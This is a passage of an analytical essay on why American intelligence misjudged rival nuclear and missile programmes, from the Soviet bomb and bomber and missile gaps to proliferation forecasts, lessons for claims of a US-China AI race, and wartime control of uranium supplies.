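In the best-documented case, someone who held the decisive clue did pass it on. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at a works in Bitterfeld, south of Berlin, reported that the plant was distilling very pure calcium, which lorries took away for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January the works was sending 30 tons a month, while all of American industry made 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury writes that calcium of that purity in such amounts could be used only in a nuclear programme, where it helps to extract uranium metal from ore. The quantities implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

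The CIA's analysts knew this by 1 June 1947, and even worked out that the calcium matched two large plutonium reactors. But they underestimated how much uranium the Soviets had and thought it was too little for a project of that size. They therefore set the calcium result aside and concluded that the Soviets could be running no more than a very small pilot reactor.

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the subject at the time, blamed hubris. Steury's explanation is that analysts trained as scientists were used to hard data and did not know what to do with a report from a spy. Machle complained that the estimates of Soviet uranium rested entirely on geological reasoning from prewar surveys. By any of these explanations, better sharing between agencies would not have helped with Bitterfeld, though it might have helped with clues that never reached the office.

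Houghton's remedy is to gather the facts about a rival in one place, which is awkward for anyone who blames concentrated knowledge. He thinks the wartime effort to assess the German bomb project succeeded because a single office under Groves controlled all of it, and that the later effort to assess the Soviet one failed because the government broke that office up. As he describes the late 1940s, knowledge about the Soviet Union was scattered while knowledge about the American project was concentrated. These two conditions could well have done different kinds of damage.

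### Estimates that suited the estimator

The standard example of self-interest shaping estimates is that the Air Force expected a Soviet bomb soon and the Navy expected one later. The new Air Force mattered more if a Soviet bomb was near. Gordin suggests that the Navy may have feared becoming obsolete, and a distant Soviet bomb kept it relevant for longer. He gives no dates for either service's estimate, so we can't tell how much self-interest shifted them.

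Individual officers did not always share their service's view. Captain William Puleston, who had headed naval intelligence in the 1930s, wrote to the vice chief of naval operations in September 1945 that the Soviets were the most likely to build atomic weapons in the near future. He thought there was little use in keeping a navy unless the United States could find out what an enemy had. He proposed sending young scientists, perhaps of Russian descent, to live in the Soviet Union for years and win the confidence of their colleagues there.

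Scientists had interests as well. Many of those who gave short estimates were campaigning for international control, the 1940s term for placing atomic technology under an international body or common rules. Their case was stronger if the monopoly was about to end anyway. Houghton thinks that by campaigning, they lost their influence with officials who wanted to keep the monopoly. Officials who disliked their politics could easily dismiss their forecasts for that reason, even though the forecasts depended on their knowledge of physics.

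Self-interest better explains why the forecasts differed than why their dates were too late, since the Air Force and the scientists both had an interest in early dates. Eberstadt's task force found that the departments' estimates were often "subjective and biased". The information monopoly was connected with this bias only indirectly, by making it harder to detect. Without the data that would let outsiders tell a biased estimate from an honest one, a member of Congress had little to go on except the witness's reputation.

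### Soviet engineers and German ones

Houghton puts the most emphasis on the reputation of each country's science. American leaders were so in awe of German science that they assumed a serious German effort would succeed, and they spent heavily to find out how far it had got. They thought Soviet science was second-rate, assumed it would fail for years, and gave low priority to tracking its progress.

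The evidence for this low opinion of the Soviets is plentiful. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the wartime project and later ran a weapons laboratory, remembered a joke that the Soviets could not yet smuggle atomic bombs into American cities in suitcases because they would first have to master the suitcase. Stimson said in August 1945 that people living under oppression could not be as mentally alert as people with a free press. When senators suggested to Groves that November that his twenty-year estimate might be wrong, he agreed and said it could be forty or fifty. Acquaintances who had visited the Soviet Union had told him that nobody under that system would dare make the mistakes such a project requires.

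Bush changed his mind in the same direction. He had warned in 1944 that the monopoly would not last, but in his 1949 book, *Modern Arms and Free Men*, he wrote that people had come to expect a longer breathing space than they did just after the war. He argued that dictatorships were badly suited to pioneering work because a scientist who contradicted an official risked exile. In September 1949 he chaired the panel that confirmed the first Soviet test. The test alone did not prove him wrong, because he was writing about a later milestone, when both sides would have large and comparable stocks of bombs.

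The low opinion of Soviet science had some basis. Trofim Lysenko, a botanist who rejected genetics, had won the Soviet leadership's support, and his chief opponent had died in prison. By 1949 some American writers claimed that ideology had damaged Soviet physics as well. But many American physicists had met their Soviet colleagues in European laboratories before the war and respected them. Pyotr Kapitza had spent more than ten years at Cambridge. In 1934 Igor Kurchatov had built what Houghton calls Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. According to a February 1946 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Soviet nuclear research was at a high level and the country could build a bomb on its own within a few years.

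None of this was secret, so the low opinion is hard to attribute to an information monopoly. Anyone could read the *Bulletin*, and people with no clearance told the suitcase joke. Prejudice could lead a person who had never seen a classified page to make a long estimate, and in Truman's case it probably did lead to one. The prejudice also persisted after the Soviet test. In October 1949, a congressional committee asked the director of the CIA how the Soviets had built a bomb so soon. Six explanations came up at the meeting, ranging from American publications to captured Germans. According to Houghton, Soviet scientific ability was not one of them, although the director briefly warned the members against thinking the Russians "dumb or something".

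### Listening to people without clearances

Outsiders who doubted Groves's estimate could not test it, because the numbers behind it were secret. Secrecy may also have made insiders less willing to listen to them. The best-known account of that effect is Ellsberg's, from a later war. In late 1968 he was advising Henry Kissinger, soon to be Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and warned him about the clearances above top secret that Kissinger would soon receive. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir.

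A person who gains access to secret information is first exhilarated, and then feels like a fool for having written about the same subjects for years without knowing that the information existed. That feeling lasts about two weeks. Afterwards he forgets that he ever lacked the information and comes to think that everyone who still lacks it is a fool. It takes him two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong and can mislead as badly as a newspaper. In the meantime he has stopped learning from people without clearances. As they talk, he wonders what they would say if they knew what he knows, which is so tiring that he gives up and stops listening. He also has to lie to them about what he knows, so he begins to think mainly about what he wants them to believe.

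Ellsberg writes in *Secrets* that he finished by comparing such information to the potion Circe used to turn shipwrecked sailors into swine. The sailors could no longer speak, so they could not help one another find the way home.

The evidence for this effect is Ellsberg's recollection of a speech he had prepared in advance, and he measured nothing, though he said he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. If the effect is real, it would explain how well-informed people could hear a good argument for an early Soviet bomb and not be persuaded. But the atomic record is a poor test of it. Szilard and the Los Alamos scientists had clearances during the war, and Houghton thinks officials discounted such people for their politics. Ignoring a cleared physicist because of his views on world government is a different mistake from the one Ellsberg described.

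Outside the Beltway's *Daniel Ellsberg Wants More Leaks* discusses an interview in which Ellsberg called classification a system that protects officials against the exposure of mistakes and false predictions. The CIA's forecasts fit that description in one respect, because they were secret and nobody outside could notice that the earliest date for a Soviet bomb had moved from 1950 to 1951 and back. The site's writer replies that the great majority of people with clearances see very little secret information. That is a reason to expect Ellsberg's effect mainly among the few people near the top who see a great deal, including those who spoke for the government on the Soviet bomb.

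### Long estimates and lost urgency

Houghton argues that poor estimates also led to more poor estimates, in what he calls a vicious cycle. American agencies collected little intelligence about the Soviet project, so analysts relied on guesses, often based only on the American and German projects. Officials concluded from these guesses that there was plenty of time and saw no hurry to improve the collection, so the next estimate was as poor as the last. Only a Soviet test was likely to break the cycle, because an agency that isn't looking for a bomb project will rarely find evidence that it has misjudged one.

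The clearest sign that long estimates reduced urgency is a November 1947 article by Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*. He reported that responsible government authorities had reassessed Soviet prospects. The "terrific sense of urgency" of 1945 had partly gone, he wrote, and "we still have time". He added that it was too early to know whether this would bring calmer decisions or complacency.

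Houghton's evidence for how the cycle began is less convincing. The Office of Strategic Services still had 10,390 people in its operational units on 30 September 1945, and their new director expected to have 1,913 left by December. The end of the war was enough to explain these cuts, without any forecast about the Soviet bomb. In August 1945 the head of Army intelligence proposed making the Alsos mission, which had investigated the German bomb project, permanent and worldwide. Groves supported the plan, although he was telling everyone that the Soviets would need a very long time to build a bomb. Houghton himself says that one major reason the plan failed was American scientists' strong opposition to a secret arms race. Scientists as a group also gave some of the shortest estimates, so here people who expected an early Soviet bomb helped leave the country without the means to watch for it.

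The shortage of qualified people had other causes too. Universities and companies offered scientists better posts and pay than the government did, and congressional investigators were accusing physicists of disloyalty. In 1949 the *New York Times* reported that between 20,000 and 50,000 scientists, engineers and technicians were still waiting for clearance, without which they could not read or dispute the estimates.

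### The argument, premise by premise

The case that concentrated knowledge made the estimates too long can be set out in five steps:

1. A few officials held the American facts about what it takes to build a bomb.
2. Most of those facts were about difficulty, so the people who held them expected a rival to be slow.
3. People who had reasons to expect an earlier date could not see those facts, or could not get a hearing.
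4. Those who made the decisions could not check the long estimates for themselves.
5. Long estimates therefore survived that open criticism would have shortened.

The first premise is secure, but the second is the weakest, because people with inside knowledge of the project made widely different forecasts. The second premise describes Groves well, but Bush and Conant supervised the same project and concluded in 1944 that the monopoly would be short. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, told Stimson that the Soviets would need three or four years. Even the industrialists, who knew the factories best, mostly gave figures well short of twenty years.

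The third premise holds in part. Groves, Szilard and the chemist Irving Langmuir all testified to Congress in the autumn of 1945, and Langmuir gave an estimate of three years. The critics therefore got a hearing, but they could not argue with Groves in public about how many barriers a diffusion plant needs. The fourth premise is true of Congress but doubtful for Truman. He could have summoned any of these people, and his acting secretary of war had given him a range that began at four years.

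Together, the premises better explain why a long estimate lasted than why anyone made it. In the German case, Groves and a small staff held nearly all the facts and their superiors could hardly check them, yet the estimate was right. But in that case Groves and his staff could send people to investigate.

Gordin attributes Groves's error mainly to a misjudgment of the Soviet economy, not to concentrated knowledge. He thinks the obstacles Groves named were real, and that scarce uranium, ruined industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves judged what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances. Stalin could strip factories from central and eastern Europe, prospect for uranium across Central Asia, keep a huge army mobilised and let an impoverished population go without, without facing unrest. Gordin argues that the physicists' forecasts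 came closest because they looked mainly at the physics, which state terror could not speed up.

This fits Groves's own conditional forecasts, since the shortest estimate he gave in October 1945, which assumed an all-out effort, was fairly close to the truth. His knowledge of factories served him reasonably well there, but he misjudged how hard Stalin would push, something he had no information about in his files.

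Gordin overstates when he writes that nobody had counted on Stalin. Bush wrote in 1949 that a tight dictatorship "can order effort, no matter how much it hurts", and still expected a long wait. Baldwin wrote in 1947 that the Soviets could concentrate on the bomb only by dangerously neglecting other major developments, and took this as a reason to think they wouldn't. Houghton also disputes part of the premise, because he thinks Groves misjudged one of the obstacles outright by not realising that low-grade uranium ore would be good enough.

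Coercion and secrecy may still have combined to distort the estimates. To correct Groves, someone had to know both how far Stalin would take coercion and how many years that would save at a plant like Hanford. The engineers who had seen the plans for Hanford were not experts on Stalin, and secrecy made it unlikely that experts on the Soviet Union had seen those plans.

Steury offers a simpler explanation, that the analysts had very little evidence and nobody gave the question much attention. By 1948 the CIA's estimating office was busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections. Its most consistent judgment was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack, which Steury thinks may have made the date of the first bomb seem less pressing. This explains well why the estimates were thin, but not why they erred on the late side, since uninformed guesses should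 be too early about as often as too late. The analysts' belief that the Soviets were short of uranium pushed the dates later, and they held it firmly enough to override the calcium evidence. Houghton would reply that the analysts neglected the question because they had estimated that the bomb was far off. The record fits both accounts, and a crowded agenda is enough to explain the inattention.

The remaining possible explanation is chance. Counting each group as one forecaster, ten of the twelve expected the bomb later than it came: Groves, Patterson's experts, Szilard, Bethe and Seitz, the CIA, Oppenheimer, Compton, the British committee, Laurence and Truman. Vandenberg, in his first guess, and some of those at the Interim Committee expected it too early. If each forecaster had been equally likely to err either way and had judged independently, at least ten of the twelve would have erred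 late about 2% of the time.

But Houghton's dissertation contains three more early estimates: those of Franck's committee, Langmuir, and the chemist Harrison Brown, who wrote in early 1946 that the United States might not be alone in another three years. With those included, ten of the fifteen estimates were late. If early and late estimates were equally likely, ten or more would be late about 15% of the time, so the result is not unusual. The estimates were also not independent. Szilard sat on Franck's committee in June and gave Congress an estimate of six years in October, so he is counted on both sides.

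Luck could therefore explain which side of the actual date most forecasts fell on, but it explains less well how far off some of them were. The forecast Groves gave the Senate in November 1945 was far too late. A forecast that was too early by the same proportion would have predicted a Soviet bomb by the summer of 1946, and none of the fifteen forecasters expected one that soon.

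## Rivals judged faster than they were, and an estimate that was right

The Soviet bomb came sooner than most American officials expected, but in other cases Americans overestimated other countries' progress. American scientists believed in 1942 that Germany was ahead of them. In the 1950s the intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet bombers and missiles that were never built or were built much later, and in the 1960s officials expected many more countries to get the bomb than did. The evidence was thin and largely secret in these cases too, so thin evidence and secrecy don't by themselves lead a government to underestimate a rival.

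### The German lead that did not exist

Houghton reports that in the summer of 1942 American scientists thought Germany was between six months and two years ahead. They had sensible reasons. German chemists had discovered fission. Germany had captured a productive uranium mine in Czechoslovakia, a large stock of Belgian ore, the only working heavy-water plant in Europe, and cyclotron laboratories in Copenhagen and Paris. It had also stopped selling Czech uranium. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, had toured American universities in the summer of 1939, turned down every job his friends arranged, and gone home.

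Most of this had been known for some time by 1942. Houghton thinks the fear peaked then because the Americans' own work was going well. In the first half of the year they found that a bomb would need less material than they had thought and would be about three times as powerful. They assumed that the Germans could build one too, which was mirror-imaging again, but this time it made the rival seem faster than it was. On 22 June Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due.

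Three weeks later Compton told James Conant that, according to apparently reliable information, the Germans had a chain reaction running, perhaps for two or three months already. He feared bombs that would scatter radioactive material over British factories. Rumours spread at the Chicago laboratory of a radioactive attack on the city on Christmas Day, and some of the scientists sent their families to the country. When Compton said this, nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction. The first ran in Chicago that December, and the Germans never achieved one.

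By Ord's account, Germany's programme began in secret at the war office in April 1939 and quickly won moderate political support, well before the American effort was properly organised. But the Germans apparently never considered a bomb that uses fast neutrons. A bomb that uses slow neutrons fizzles because the heat drives the uranium apart before much of it has split. In 1942, the year of Compton's warnings, the Nazi leadership decided against a full-scale effort. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials.

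The Americans took much longer to check the German threat than to act on it. Roosevelt approved the move from research to production on 17 June 1942. Groves's Alsos mission reached Italy only in December 1943 and learned little there. Late in 1944 it found papers that German scientists had left in Strasbourg, which convinced the mission's scientists that Germany was far behind and would not have a bomb in time for the war.

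The discovery did not stop the American project. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were already running, and the war with Japan went on. Alsos stayed in Europe with the new task of keeping German scientists, laboratories and uranium out of Soviet hands. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, heard in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter and resigned. He was the only scientist who left for that reason. He recalled in 1985 that the colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity, because they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the Pacific.

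### Ten bombers that looked like forty

The CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the "bomber gap" to a Moscow air display in 1955. The Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers, probably all that existed, past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft out of service, concluded that the Soviets might have up to 40.

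Between 1955 and 1957 the American agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviets never had more than 150, plus about 50 used for aerial refuelling. The trick at the air display explains only a small part of that error. The analysts had also assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large bomber fleet. In their estimate of March 1956, they acknowledged relying on judgments about what those leaders would think they needed, and warned that the Soviets might prefer to concentrate on missiles, as they did.

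The bomber gap closed within about three years because the United States could now photograph the Soviet Union from the air. The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, made five flights over the country in the summer of 1956. Its photographs disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, according to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The agencies had forecast about 220 heavy bombers of both main types for mid-1957. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* put the number in service at 65 to 85 and questioned the forecast of 800 by mid-1960. According to a White House note, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the agencies expected 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers by 1959 when they made their 1957 forecast, and lowered that to 100 to 150 in 1958.

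Garthoff notes that in the same years the Americans also underestimated Soviet medium bombers, military spending and uranium production. Medium bombers could reach North America only on one-way missions, so the most alarming overestimate was of the aircraft that threatened American cities.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Until then, American forecasters had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the actual date, which Garthoff puts at 1961. After Sputnik they moved their forecasts to 1958 or 1959, so a real Soviet success made the forecasts less accurate.

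The table shows how many ICBMs on launchers American agencies estimated the Soviet Union had or would have. Most of the figures come from three National Intelligence Estimates, the joint forecasts of all the agencies: *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960), and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from a CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the figure from 1957 comes from Garthoff.

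| Date of estimate | Date it refers to | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | | |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | Towards the high side | |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | Joint figure |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75 to 125 | About 250 | Joint figure |

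The actual number in 1961 was four. The Air Force's 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 50 times too high, the CIA's was more than 37 times too high, and that of the Army and Navy, which had the best record, was more than 12 times too high. The services' forecasts differed more for later years. Soviet deployment levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, so the Army and Navy's figure of 200 for mid-1963 was at most about two years early. In June 1961 the Air Force was still forecasting up to 1,450 missiles by mid-1966, a number the Soviets reached in 1971.

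In their estimate of August 1960, the agencies admitted they had not identified a single operational Soviet launch site or any training of missile troops. The CIA's director still expected 400 launchers within three years. The head of Army intelligence objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The agencies had also disagreed about a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force took it as a sign that the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the Soviets had run into trouble. The Soviets had decided to build only a handful of their cumbersome first missile and wait for a better one.

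Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap in the summer of 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the gap at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that the new estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs. But the declassified text gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, because the analysts had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas and allowed for sites they had missed. The Air Force still dissented.

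According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, after correcting the error the agencies tended to underestimate Soviet missile forces during the 1960s, especially in forecasts several years ahead, because they did not realise how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match the United States.

### The nuclear powers that never came

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who runs grant-making on nuclear risks at a philanthropic organisation, tells the story in the magazine Asterisk. Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did so by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later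 built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The other four never built one. After the Indian test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the means and motive to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built nuclear weapons since, and nine countries have them today.

These forecasts were fairly accurate about ability. Many of the countries on the lists could have built a bomb, and about a dozen seriously considered it or made a start. But the forecasters wrongly assumed that a country able to build one would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the physical ability, a generalization from three or four cases.

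The forecasts may also have failed partly because governments acted on them. The United States and the Soviet Union expected many more countries to build nuclear weapons and worked together to prevent it, through the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, promises to defend allies who gave up the bomb, and later export controls. If those efforts worked, the forecasts could have been reasonable even though they did not come true. Robichaud gives more weight to the countries' own choices, since the treaty was weak at first and most governments decided that a bomb was not worth having.

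### China's test, announced in advance

On 29 September 1964 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced that China might soon test its first nuclear device. China tested it 17 days later, on 16 October. Washington had learned of the first Soviet test only after it happened, from dust on an aircraft filter.

The longer-range forecasts had been fairly good too. In December 1960 the intelligence agencies named 1963 as the most probable year for a first Chinese test and said it might come in 1964. Their best guess, made nearly four years before the test, was about a year early. Groves's estimate, made about as long before the first Soviet test, was off by 16 years.

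In the last months, satellite photographs showed a test site at Lop Nor in the western desert, with a tower for the device. On 26 August 1964 the agencies reported that the site could be ready in about two months, yet the same estimate judged that China would probably not test until after the end of the year. The analysts could not see what material China would use. They expected a plutonium bomb and thought China had too little plutonium, but the Chinese used uranium-235 from a plant whose progress the analysts had misjudged. Rusk's announcement proved right because officials gave more weight to the tower than to the estimate's conclusion. He also had an easier task than anyone in 1945, because by September 1964 the preparations were visible and he did not have to give a date.

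### What decided the direction of the error

When Americans had little evidence about a rival, they relied on their existing opinion of its abilities. They admired German science, so they took a gap in the evidence as a sign of successful secrecy. Four years later they had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, so they took a similar gap as a sign of failure. Sputnik raised that opinion, and by 1960 the lack of visible missile sites did not stop the Air Force from forecasting hundreds. A strong prior opinion can be right, however. American intelligence hardly looked for a Japanese bomb because it thought Japan had too few physicists and too little uranium, and Japan never came close to building one.

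The services' estimates also tended to follow their budget interests. The Air Force, which would receive the money for bombers and missiles if the Soviets had many of them, consistently gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave the lowest. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its figure for mid-1961 was much closer to the Air Force's than to the Army's. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs but rather poor ones of shorter-range missiles, so assumptions mattered independently of budgets.

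Observation reduced errors, whether estimates were too high or too low. U-2 flights and satellites led the United States to lower two exaggerated estimates of the Soviet threat within a few years. Between 1945 and 1949 it had no comparable means of observation, and it underestimated Soviet progress until the Soviet test.

Estimates also depend on what a rival wants others to believe. Stalin hid his bomb project, partly because he had reason to fear an attack before the bomb was finished. Nikita Khrushchev had few missiles but claimed to have many, because bluffing was cheaper than building them. Observers who rely on what a rival chooses to show will tend to underrate one that hides its progress and overrate one that exaggerates it.

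Most of these errors were also more about intentions than skill. Soviet engineers could have built more ICBMs by 1961, and Swedish ones could probably have built a bomb, but their governments chose not to. Groves had made the opposite mistake about Stalin. Evidence about factories could still help. By Garthoff's account, the CIA lowered the bomber forecasts partly by using information from U-2 flights to study Soviet aircraft plants.

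### Racing against a rival who may not be racing

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, and Christian Ruhl conclude from this history that policy makers should check a claim that a rival is racing before they act on it (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They borrow the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that doesn't fit the threats a country actually faces.

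Belfield's main examples are the race against Hitler for the bomb and the missile gap. In both, able and well-meaning people urged their government into a crash programme against a rival that was not running one. He thinks this brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. Nobody can verify these figures, because they depend on what the United States would have done without the fear. The Soviets made the same mistake after Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. They assumed that he was cheating and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

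But waiting for proof can be fatal if the rival is real. The scientists of 1942 could not have known what Speer would decide, and if Germany had been building a bomb as fast as it could, proof in late 1944 would have come too late. Belfield concedes that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew, and he and Ruhl also call vigilance critical. Estimators in the 1950s made the same argument. Garthoff writes that they believed an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance.

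Let *p* be the probability that the rival is really racing, *L* the loss from being unprepared if it is, and *C* the harm done by racing against nobody. Racing is better if *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *L* is ten times *C*, any probability above one in eleven is enough. The estimators of the 1950s treated *C* as little more than wasted money, in which case almost any suspicion justifies a build-up. Belfield's cases are meant to show that *C* is large, since it includes dangerous weapons arriving earlier than they had to.

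The formula leaves out two things. First, a rival can see a build-up and respond, starting the race that the build-up was meant to win. Garthoff says American estimators almost never considered this. Second, a government can spend money on finding out what *p* is while it prepares, as Compton urged in June 1942. But the answer is useful only if someone is prepared to stop when the threat turns out to be small, and in 1944 only Rotblat was prepared to do so.

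Belfield applied the argument to AI in 2022. He worried that people who fear advanced AI would come to support an American sprint towards it because they believed, perhaps wrongly, that China was sprinting. He suggested looking for signs that are hard to hide: leading researchers who stop publishing, large concentrations of computing power, and government spending. Robichaud agrees that observers can find the big data centres, but notes that it is hard to tell from outside what they are used for. AI projects have no equivalent of a nuclear test tower, which has an obvious purpose.

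Those who think the race is real already treat it as a reason to act. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 wanted the United States to reach artificial general intelligence first. Whether that race is real depends on whether China is pursuing the same milestone, and its government's published plans mostly describe a different one. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 focuses on using AI across industry, science and public services. It aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could win a race to adopt AI without building anything like a superintelligence.

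Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plan. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in February 2025 that artificial general intelligence was the company's primary aim, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. The start-up DeepSeek has the same stated goal. Someone who believes in the race can reasonably answer Belfield that a state doesn't need its own crash programme if its companies are running one and it can direct them later. A national crash programme, or the lack of one, doesn't show how close Chinese models are to American ones.

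Official statements are weak evidence of whether China has a crash AI programme. Beijing would publish Xi Jinping's calls for shared AI and the Global Times editorial if it had no such programme, and also if it had one and wanted Washington to slow down. American companies that ask for money or lighter regulation gain when China appears fast, much as the Air Force gained when the Soviet missile force appeared large. The public evidence supports the claim that China is competing hard in AI. It gives much less support to the claim that the Chinese state is secretly racing to build superintelligence, although a well-hidden effort would leave little public evidence.

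## Control of a scarce input: uranium and chips

A *scarce input* is a material or component that a technology needs and that few suppliers control. After 1945 the United States had little information about the Soviet bomb project, but it tried to buy up the uranium the project needed. The purchases slowed the Soviets, but they also led American analysts to rely too heavily on an estimate of the Soviet uranium supply. American limits on selling advanced chips to China apply the same idea to AI, and forecasters could repeat the analysts' mistake.

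### Buying up the ore

Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust on 13 June 1944. Its main purpose was to secure uranium and thorium outside American and British Commonwealth territory, according to an editor's note to a memorandum by David Lilienthal, who later chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission. (Reactors can make bomb material from thorium as well as uranium.) Groves chaired the Trust, which bought mineral rights while a secret survey called Murray Hill searched for deposits around the world. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, according to the Nuclear Museum.

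Most of the uranium came from the Belgian Congo. The 1944 agreement in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs* provided for a contract for about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, containing about 1,320 tonnes of uranium. By Ord's figures, the whole wartime plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes, so this contract alone could have supplied it more than twice over.

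Groves described the Trust's methods in December 1945 to the Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that supervised it. He wanted to mine the best ore as early as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. The Trust was also trying to get complete control of Portugal's uranium, because it was enough for a country to do extensive experiments. In the Indian state of Travancore, mining of thorium-bearing sands had stopped, and the Trust's governments controlled exports. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the members approved a policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits. Patterson, by then secretary of war, saw no alternative until other powers gave adequate assurances.

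### How much of the world's uranium the Trust controlled

Gordin writes that the Trust monopolised 97% of the world's known uranium, while Ord says that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the high-grade ore by the end of the war. The 97% was originally a share of output from countries that were already producing, rather than of known uranium. It appears in Groves's letter to Patterson of 3 December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust* (Groves 1945), which gives lower shares for undeveloped deposits.

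| What Groves counted | Trust countries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large deposits of lower grade, fit for early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost is no object | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

The last row matters most for a forecast about Stalin, who was willing to disregard cost. Groves wrote that the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but he treated this as a reason for confidence. The committee heard that working such deposits would take a revolution in extraction methods, and Groves told it that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, though he warned that all his percentages were rough and that complete control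 of the world's uranium was impossible.

### What the shortage did to the Soviet project

People who relied on the Trust were right if they expected a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviets, but wrong if they expected it to stop them or thought the reserves known in Washington were a good measure of how much uranium the Soviets could find.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, asked for 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor. He started with 700 grams of powder left over from before the war, according to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. Soviet forces found a stock of uranium in defeated Germany, and Kurchatov estimated, as Ord cites, that it brought forward the start of the first plutonium reactor by about a year. The physicists must therefore have been waiting for uranium for much of that time. If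 nothing else would have delayed them, the American monopoly would have lasted about five years without the German stock.

Poor ore made uranium harder for the Soviets to produce, but not impossible. Steury defines high-grade ore as at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with only 1 or 2%. Before processing losses, a tonne of uranium takes at most two tonnes of high-grade ore, or 50 to 100 tonnes of the 1 or 2% ore. Using the poorer ore mostly meant more digging and chemical work, which Stalin could order people to do.

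The known reserves were a poor guide to what the Soviets could find because uranium had had few uses before the war and hardly anyone had looked for it. In August 1945 nobody knew that Europe's richest deposits lay in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany. The Historical Association says the reputation of the old mines at Jáchymov, just across the Czech border, drew attention away from them. A Soviet-led search of Saxony began on 14 September 1945. The miners produced only 17.2 tonnes of uranium in 1946, but the enterprise had around 200,000 workers by 1950 or 1951. According to Wismut's company history, uranium from the Ore Mountains, which run along the border, went into the first Soviet bomb.

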